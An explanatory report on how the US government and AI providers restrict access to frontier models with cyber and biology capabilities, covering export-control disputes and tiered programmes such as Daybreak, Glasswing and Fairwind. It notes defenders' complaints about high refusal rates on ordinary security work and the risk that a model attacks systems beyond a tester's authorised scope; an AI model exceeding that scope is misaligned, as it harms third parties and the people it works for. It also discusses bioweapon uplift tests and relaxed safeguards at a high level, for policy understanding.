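OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the White House finished its framework for reviewing models. A limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got it first. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

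The government's part in this launch is much less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra reached the Critical level and describes the company's safeguards, but it does not mention a government review. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), lists the US government among the first testers of the full version. Even if that is right, it does not show that the government decided who else could use the model. None of these accounts establishes whether officials approved the Daybreak organisations. The withheld records might settle this, but outsiders cannot match them to particular launches while the government keeps them secret.

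The table compares the cases.

| Model | What the government did | Who had access in the meantime | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users after launch | No customers | About 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Required the same licence | No customers until 26 June, then a group of US organisations | 14 days until the first approval; other partners were still waiting on 30 June |
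| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview before launch | About 20 approved companies at first | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Received notice of OpenAI's own delay; any later role is unclear | Selected Daybreak Access organisations at launch | "Coming days" after launch for paying users |

The delays in the table were short, but a delay of unknown length is harder for companies to plan around. Anthropic's customers lost a working product without warning and did not know when it would return, while OpenAI's customers were waiting for a product they had never had.

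### Is using a hosted model an export?

The action against Anthropic depended on a legal claim that Commerce had not tested before. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations. It sent an "is informed" letter, a notice that a single company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Commerce had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the Anthropic case the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

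Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing the two provisions Commerce had cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this choice odd, because the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It might justify controlling the two models, but it does not settle whether merely using one counts as receiving an export.

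If an engineer in Toulouse types a question into a model on a server in Virginia, the U.S. Commerce Department could try to treat the model's weights, its answer or the engineer's access as the export.

Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, or parameters, the easiest part to bring under export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay in Virginia when the engineer asks the model a question. A control on the weights alone would affect foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly, but not ordinary customers.

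The model's answer does reach the engineer in France. American rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so a detailed answer about how to cool a turbine blade in a jet engine might itself count as technology. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some AI output, such as information that would help a foreign state launch a cyberattack. The Harvard essay replies that Commerce imposed its licence requirement on the models as a whole, without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Treating answers as technology would also not explain why the engineer needed a licence to have the model correct a cover letter.

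Commerce could fully justify the June directive only by treating access itself as an export, or by showing that only a complete ban could stop dangerous answers from getting out. Whether a ban was necessary depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for treating the directive as an ordinary use of the law. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is clearly dual-use. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later.

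Commerce could also argue that access lets users slowly extract the technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. The argument is stronger against a rival laboratory making millions of requests than against the engineer in Toulouse.

The existing export rules mostly seem not to cover access to a hosted model. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and a hosted model reaches its users in much the same way.

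The Harvard essay also draws a comparison with ordinary software. Showing source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign national in the United States can be a deemed export. The regulations exclude object code, the form a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. If the chance of such reverse engineering does not make releasing object code a deemed export, the chance of distillation should not make every chat one either. However, the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States, so the comparison is more useful for foreign nationals there than for users abroad. For users abroad, the simpler objection to treating chats as exports is that the model never leaves its American server.

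In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein says the House felt the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered the remote use of software. The vote is useful evidence of how lawmakers understood the rules, though one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot decide what a 2018 statute means.

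These points suggest that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export under current regulations. Commerce has a better case for treating particular answers as exports when they contain controlled information. It might also try to change the regulations, since Congress appears to have accepted its authority to define "export" broadly enough to include deemed exports. An open rule change would be slower than a letter, but it would give companies notice of what the government considers an export.

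### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It employed remote developers in Canada and lost access when the restrictions took effect, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion argued that no existing export classification covered cloud access to a model. It also claimed that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported.

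One of those other statutes was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions. It bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that the models' output qualified. The argument would matter only if the government relied on the sanctions law, since the Export Control Reform Act has no such limit.

Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Commerce could have replied that Congress has expressly told it to control exports of sensitive technology. The court would then have had to decide whether that instruction was clear enough to cover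 a chatbot's foreign users.

In *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Forecast International doubted that a legal challenge would succeed, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a June essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The essay might make officials' fears look more reasonable to a judge, but it is not evidence that using a model is an export. Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions.

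The court never decided these questions. Legion sued 11 days after the directive, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion dropped the case after its access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court is known to have ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could make the same claim about another company's model. If Commerce again withdrew the controls within weeks, that case might also end before a judge ruled.

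## How do AI providers gate cybersecurity capability?

The US government has intervened in only a few launches. Most security teams get access to restricted models through programmes run by the providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had one by autumn 2026. OpenAI began by verifying users, Anthropic by choosing about 50 organisations, and Google by offering access through its cloud business. By December, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes had become similar. Both take applications and sort users into tiers by how closely their work resembles an attack.

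### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. The company had just added stronger safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its best model for security work at the time, and expected them to interrupt some legitimate users. Those users could get verified to avoid the interruptions. Teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders. Early recipients included Trail of Bits, which does vulnerability research, and Semgrep, which works on software supply chain security.

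In April the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. It also added tiers that gave users more access if they passed stronger verification. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks, including binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts need this skill to study malware, which rarely comes with source code, but it can also help attackers find flaws in commercial software.

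Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's expansion with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview a week earlier. OpenAI was trying to reach many defenders while screening out attackers, but most of the organisations it named that month were large, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, for testing.

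In May, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). It also introduced the name Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as a more open rival to Anthropic's scheme.

Daybreak is an OpenAI brand, not a separate consortium. "Daybreak Access" is the current name for Trusted Access for Cyber, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI also uses "Daybreak" for a set of security tools in Codex, its coding product, and for a network of firms that build on its models. A company can therefore be a "Daybreak partner" because it sells a security product, while a freelance researcher can have "Daybreak access" without being a partner.

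### What Daybreak Blue and Red unlock

OpenAI created its current tiers on 10 August, when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. Before the launch, defenders had complained about high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

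The Blue tier mainly relaxes the safeguard classifiers outside the model. The Red tier also provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse requests less often.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the effect of this second change by counting how often each model answered a set of advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or chain several flaws into one attack.

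| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, Blue would allow only about five more than the general tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete 950. The test deliberately used work that Blue is not meant for, so Blue may still be useful to a team analysing malware. The test also measured how often requests were answered, not how good the answers were.

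The specialised model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but worse in another that scored how well models found and reported flaws. OpenAI thought the specialised model's reports were sometimes too short. A team that mostly needs clear write-ups for its developers might do better with the general model, even if the team qualifies for Red.

Blue also covers only some of OpenAI's models. At the end of November, it reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Blue users also got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models if their organisation had Red approval as well. The newer GPT-6.2 models kept standard safeguards unless the user had Red.

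A hospital's security team with Blue can take apart a ransomware sample on GPT-6 Sol with fewer interruptions, but the standard safeguards return if it moves to GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI probably waits to loosen safeguards on a new model because the model is also better at attacks. Smaller defenders on Blue therefore get looser safeguards only on older models, though OpenAI said in November that it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to them.

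All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give all Red organisations access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, but its help pages still listed the separate approval as a requirement on 30 November.

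OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains. This addresses a danger that vetting users cannot, because even if an honest tester asks the model to attack one server, it might move on to another that the tester has no right to touch.

Daybreak had reached 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In it, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to use within six months. Water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks have priority. A week later, OpenAI said every verified government body would be approved for Blue at half the usual price. Government teams can also request Red at full price.

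### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Project Glasswing launched on 7 April with twelve named organisations, including Anthropic. The others were Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

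Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads as input and writes as output.

The aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. If the makers of operating systems and browsers could fix their worst flaws first, attackers who later got such a model would find less to exploit. This is a reason to favour organisations whose software many others use, since a fix at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects far more people than a fix at one hospital.

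Anthropic used the same logic when it added about 150 organisations on 2 June. It looked for codebases on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group covered more than 15 countries and included sectors that were poorly represented in the April group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. A hand-picked list of about 200 could not grow to that size, so the company planned to rely on an application scheme it already ran for weaker models.

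### The Cyber Verification Program

That scheme was the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had promised in a footnote to the April announcement for professionals whose legitimate work triggered the safeguards on its public models. An early version of the programme's help page describes it as free and limited to the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos (Anthropic). It had a single level of access, so a penetration tester and a malware analyst got the same permissions.

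On 6 October, Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now divides the work as follows:

- Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, the development of exploits and attack tools, and red teaming, in which a team imitates an attacker to test an organisation's defences.
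- Specialized Access adds tests of critical systems, such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, as well as research into the most dangerous techniques.

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation, and Specialized Access up to 25. All the tiers forbid destroying data on a large scale, knocking services offline and causing physical damage. Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards still apply to anyone approved for cybersecurity.

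Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. This practice, which began with the Mythos 5 controls in June, is thus now routine in at least one programme. Anthropic does not describe government involvement in reviews for the other tiers.

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, so an organisation's tier now depends partly on when it joined. A power company that joined Glasswing in June has Specialized Access, while a similar company applying now would usually get Defense Access. The older members may well need the higher tier. Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for it. They must show that they are authorised to attack such systems in tests and that Red Team Access blocks work they need to do.

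### Access to Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is available in all three tiers. In April, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Now freelancers who look for security flaws in return for rewards can apply to use one through Defense Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the users as "vetted organizations", but the Defense Access help page includes individuals and explains how Mythos works on their subscriptions. Individuals on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, must buy usage credits to run it.

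Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for a million input tokens and $40 for a million output tokens, about a third of those it announced in April. If a security team had the model read 50 million tokens of code and write 5 million tokens of analysis, the work would cost $600, down from $1,875. A faster version costs twice as much.

Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, above the restricted Mythos 5.1's 61.7%. Much of the difference between what verified and ordinary customers can do therefore comes from the safeguards rather than the model.

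GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% in the same results. This score is of little use for judging which company's model is better, because each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks.

Access also depends on how a customer buys the model. Customers of Google's cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform can apply for every tier. Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, does not yet let Anthropic's staff review conversations flagged by safety systems, so only organisations exempt from Anthropic's data retention rules can use the programme there.

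### Google's Fairwind Program and other providers

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. It came with CodeMender, a tool that directs the model to find a flaw, write a fix and check that it works. Google argued that a cheap model with good tools would suit many defenders better than an expensive frontier model. It reported more than 650 partners worldwide at launch (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). They were governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and makers of widely used technology.

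Google added a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a month. It offered the model to trusted defenders first, without the usual cyber safeguards, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Fairwind members thus got both earlier access and looser safeguards, while OpenAI's Blue users often wait longer for reduced refusals on new models.

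Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis for defence or academic research. Only an organisation's own security, incident response or penetration testing staff may use the models. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so those that use another cloud provider have to become Google Cloud customers first. Google Cloud customers outside the programme can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

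Microsoft takes part in its competitors' schemes as a founding member of Glasswing and a seller of Claude through Foundry, but this does not show whether it has a gated cyber programme for its own models. Shao's comparison of companies courting security customers covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Microsoft, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, any of which may still have one.

### How the designs compare

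A security team choosing between providers would start with the work it needs to do.

| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and patching its own code | General tier | General tier | CodeMender with public models |
| Malware analysis | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access | Fairwind |
| Penetration testing and attack simulation | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access | Fairwind |
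| Attack tests on power grids or interbank transfers | No separate tier | Specialized Access | No separate tier |

Reverse engineering is harder to assign to a tier. OpenAI groups it with authorised offensive testing, but also lists malware analysis, which often requires reverse engineering, among the uses of Blue. Anthropic does not name reverse engineering in any tier. A team that relies on it would have to describe the task in its application and see what the safeguards allow.

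The next table compares how the programmes admit users and what they offer. Prices are per million tokens.

| Programme | Who may apply | How they get in | What it unlocks | Price or credits | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults on paid plans, organisations, governments | Application | Fewer refusals on selected general models | Half price for verified government bodies; subsidies for some other defenders | 30 November 2026 |
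| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Application, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general models | Full commercial price for government bodies | 30 November 2026 |
| Anthropic Project Glasswing | Makers of critical software and infrastructure operators | Selection by Anthropic | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Up to $100 million in shared credits, then $25 input and $125 output for Mythos Preview | Members moved to Specialized Access from 6 October 2026 |
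| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Application | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for defensive work | Mythos 5.2 from $8 input and $40 output | 2 December 2026 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations with Enterprise or API accounts | Application | The same models for authorised attacks | As above | 2 December 2026 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations with Enterprise or API accounts | Application, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | The same models for high-risk tests of critical systems | As above | 2 December 2026 |
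| Google Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and other Google Cloud customers | Request through a Google Cloud account team | Gemini cyber models with CodeMender, and Argon without cyber safeguards | None listed | 28 November 2026 |

The membership figures are a poor measure of openness. OpenAI's 2,000 organisations and workspaces include many on Blue, which allows little offensive work, whereas Glasswing's 200 or so members had access to Anthropic's strongest cyber model. Google's 650 partners joined when Fairwind offered the smaller Flash Cyber model, and it is unclear how many have since received Argon.

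### Using a restricted model directly or through a product

A company can also benefit from a restricted model without joining any of these programmes, by buying a security product that uses the model. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, began using Mythos 5 for its scans in August and now uses Mythos 5.2.

Claude Security is open to businesses with Claude Enterprise contracts. After an administrator turns it on, a user picks a collection of code to scan. Mythos looks for flaws in the background and lists each one with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The user can't ask Mythos a question or tell it to attack something. If the user wants help applying a fix, a different model does that work, unless the company has its own Mythos access. A person must approve every fix. Anthropic charges for the scan at the customer's normal token rates.

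Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model is most dangerous when a malicious user can steer it. With direct access, that user can ask for proof that a flaw is real, then for a working exploit, then for a way to hide the attack. Someone who receives only a list of flaws and fixes can't ask the model for any of these.

This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because an attacker with a list of serious flaws could still write the exploits by hand or with another model. Anthropic says customers use the product on code they own, but the announcement does not explain how the company checks this. Checking matters most for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code and scan it, and the same flaw may exist in thousands of other companies' systems.

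For defenders, the product's limits are also its main drawback. A regional bank with four security staff and an Enterprise contract, for example, could scan its payment software with Claude Security without first applying to the Cyber Verification Program. But if the scan reported a flaw in the login page, the bank could not have Mythos attack a test copy to find out whether the flaw is exploitable. It would need direct access to Mythos, or a testing firm that has it, to do that.

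When Anthropic admits a testing firm to the programme, its approval covers only internal work at first, so the firm must get separate approval for each service it offers to clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and give a client, such as a bank, a report that they have checked. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers prompt the restricted model themselves.

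OpenAI similarly lets Daybreak users test other people's systems with explicit permission, but they may not pass their access on to customers or build it into a product. Companies that want to do so apply to the Daybreak Defense Network, which had produced more than 35 products and services by September. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists several, including a CrowdStrike product that uses the cyber models to rank risks in a customer's cloud systems and suggest fixes. It also lists a SentinelOne service in which the company's own experts use the models to examine code and malware for clients.

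Membership of the network does not guarantee that a product runs on a restricted model. The entry for the security firm Darktrace mentions only "OpenAI models", which could be generally available ones, and Cisco was still validating its use of Daybreak in early December. Buyers would have to ask the vendor which model the product uses and whether it is finished.

Customers also depend on the vendor keeping its approval. Anthropic can remove a vendor from its programme for serving customers through an unapproved product, and those customers could then lose the service even if they had done nothing wrong.

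## How is access to AI for biological research gated?

Life scientists waited longer than security teams for Anthropic's best models. Security teams got a Mythos model in April 2026, but *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in Anthropic's life-science programme only in August. OpenAI has offered vetted companies a specialised biology model since April. The providers set these access restrictions themselves because the threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability, though Anthropic developed its programme with the US government.

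### Why biology is harder to gate than software

A penetration tester can show a provider written permission from the system's owner, but a virologist has no equivalent, because no client can consent on behalf of the people a pathogen might harm. The provider has to judge the purpose of the work, and peaceful and hostile projects often use the same methods. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Similarly, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

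Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them in biology. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and joint pain, and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic could not tell whether the intentions behind such work were benign, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The company closed accounts because the users had combined sensitive research with efforts to hide their location and purpose. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* mentions other cases involving bird flu, toxins and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

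Harm in biology is also harder to undo. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days, which is why Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. A vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and produce, and it comes too late for people already infected. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that the company is paying for trusted developers to use its biology model, to try to give defenders some of the same advantage. But preparedness tools still depend on laboratories, factories and clinics.

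Biology is safer than software in one respect, because making a pathogen takes manual skill, while code that a model writes can run immediately. Someone has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and work out why an experiment failed, and written instructions only partly convey how to do this. But Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and widely available equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. If so, practical knowledge accounts for more of the remaining difficulty, and it matters a great deal whether AI models can supply it.

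### The capability tests behind the restrictions

Götting and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* to measure this practical knowledge. Its 322 questions describe virology laboratory problems, often with an image, and test-takers must identify every true statement in a list to get a question right. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. The questions were written to be hard to answer with a web search, which partly explains the low human scores. Diagnosing a failed experiment on paper is still easier than repeating it successfully in the laboratory.

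Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%. The extra help that a model gives beyond other sources is called uplift. The company then adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not rule out the risk of uplift to a novice terrorist, though it was not claiming to know that the model was dangerous, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

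In 2026 Anthropic put more weight on its models' scientific abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a test in which Mythos 5 used protein design software without human help, choosing where on a target a new protein should attach and recovering from failures. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred its molecular biology hypotheses to those of the weaker Opus models about 80% of the time. By August the company had concluded that Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

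The drug design test measured beneficial work, so that conclusion assumes the same skills transfer to harmful projects. This is plausible, but a company cannot safely test it in full. In Anthropic's later results, the best model, Mythos 5.2, scored 85.1% on a protein design test, only slightly ahead of the next one, the generally available Opus 5.5, which scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. As in cybersecurity, the safeguards account for much of the difference between what vetted and ordinary users can do.

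The most direct laboratory evidence on novices is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without AI models. They attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

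So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than Mythos 5.2. Even so, the trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on written questions as proof that a novice could do the work. It provides less evidence about trained scientists with money and equipment, whom Anthropic cited as one reason for widening its biology safeguards in June 2026.

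### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad block on biology because narrowing it first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define sensitive content, asked experts for feedback and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported on 7 August that the retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%.

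Patients asking about test results and doctors asking clinical questions benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". Some users' experience may therefore differ from the average. A hospital might rarely encounter the safeguard now, while a virology laboratory could find most of its questions among the 15% of fallbacks that remain.

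Anthropic also has a support scheme that makes the general tier cheaper for academic scientists, but it is not trusted access because it does not relax the safeguards. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, can get a plan for the whole group and apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic said in August that participants in biology and chemistry would stay on Opus models.

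Researchers who need more have to join the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In September, Anthropic was still inviting selected US organisations to join, according to R&D World. By December, researchers could apply, though Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations.

The programme relaxes the biology safeguards without removing them all. Anthropic originally planned in June to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones, but it now describes a refined set of safeguards that is more permissive for biology. Its usage policy also forbids every customer from developing biological weapons. A vetted laboratory may therefore still have some requests blocked, and approval for biology is unlikely to unlock hacking tasks.

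Anthropic's data retention terms are stricter for life scientists than for some security teams. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Eligible cyber customers who already had a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic stores none of their data, can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has announced no such exception for life scientists, although it is developing a system that would run the safety checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, a drug company has to decide whether it can let Anthropic store details of an unpatented compound.

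### OpenAI's biology programmes, and Google

OpenAI offers both general models and a specialised family called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Permitted work includes vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and investors' assessments of life-science companies. An organisation may use the access only for the activities in its approved application, and it must tell OpenAI about material changes, such as a move from developing a diagnostic test to designing vaccines.

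OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for US companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists the original conditions for access: legitimate research with clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and a secure environment limited to approved users. OpenAI opened the model family to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

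OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two levels of access now available. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reading literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery users get an older model with tighter safeguards and stricter monitoring, so an organisation that passes the harder review for Research is monitored less strictly and gets a better model. OpenAI decides which level an applicant qualifies for, and moving up requires another review.

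| Programme | Who can apply | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Some safeguards remain; 30-day data retention by default |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | General models for biology | Only the work in the approved application |
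| Rosalind Discovery | Eligible organisations | An older Rosalind model | Stricter monitoring; internal use only |
| Rosalind Research | Eligible organisations that pass a further review | The newest Rosalind models | Internal use only; separate approval for the API |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind on a business plan | No API access; approval covers the laboratory, not the university |

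Google's Fairwind Program is for security teams, and its best-known access restriction in biology applies to a single tool, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Since November 2024, Google DeepMind has given the model's parameters to academic researchers who apply, for non-commercial use only, while others can run a limited version on its server. These terms protect a commercial asset as well as limiting misuse.

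### Specialised biological design tools

AlphaFold is a biological design tool, a type of software trained on molecular data such as protein structures or genomes rather than mainly on ordinary text. Such a tool can propose a protein that should attach to a chosen target. Language models, which can explain experiments, increasingly operate these tools for users, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test.

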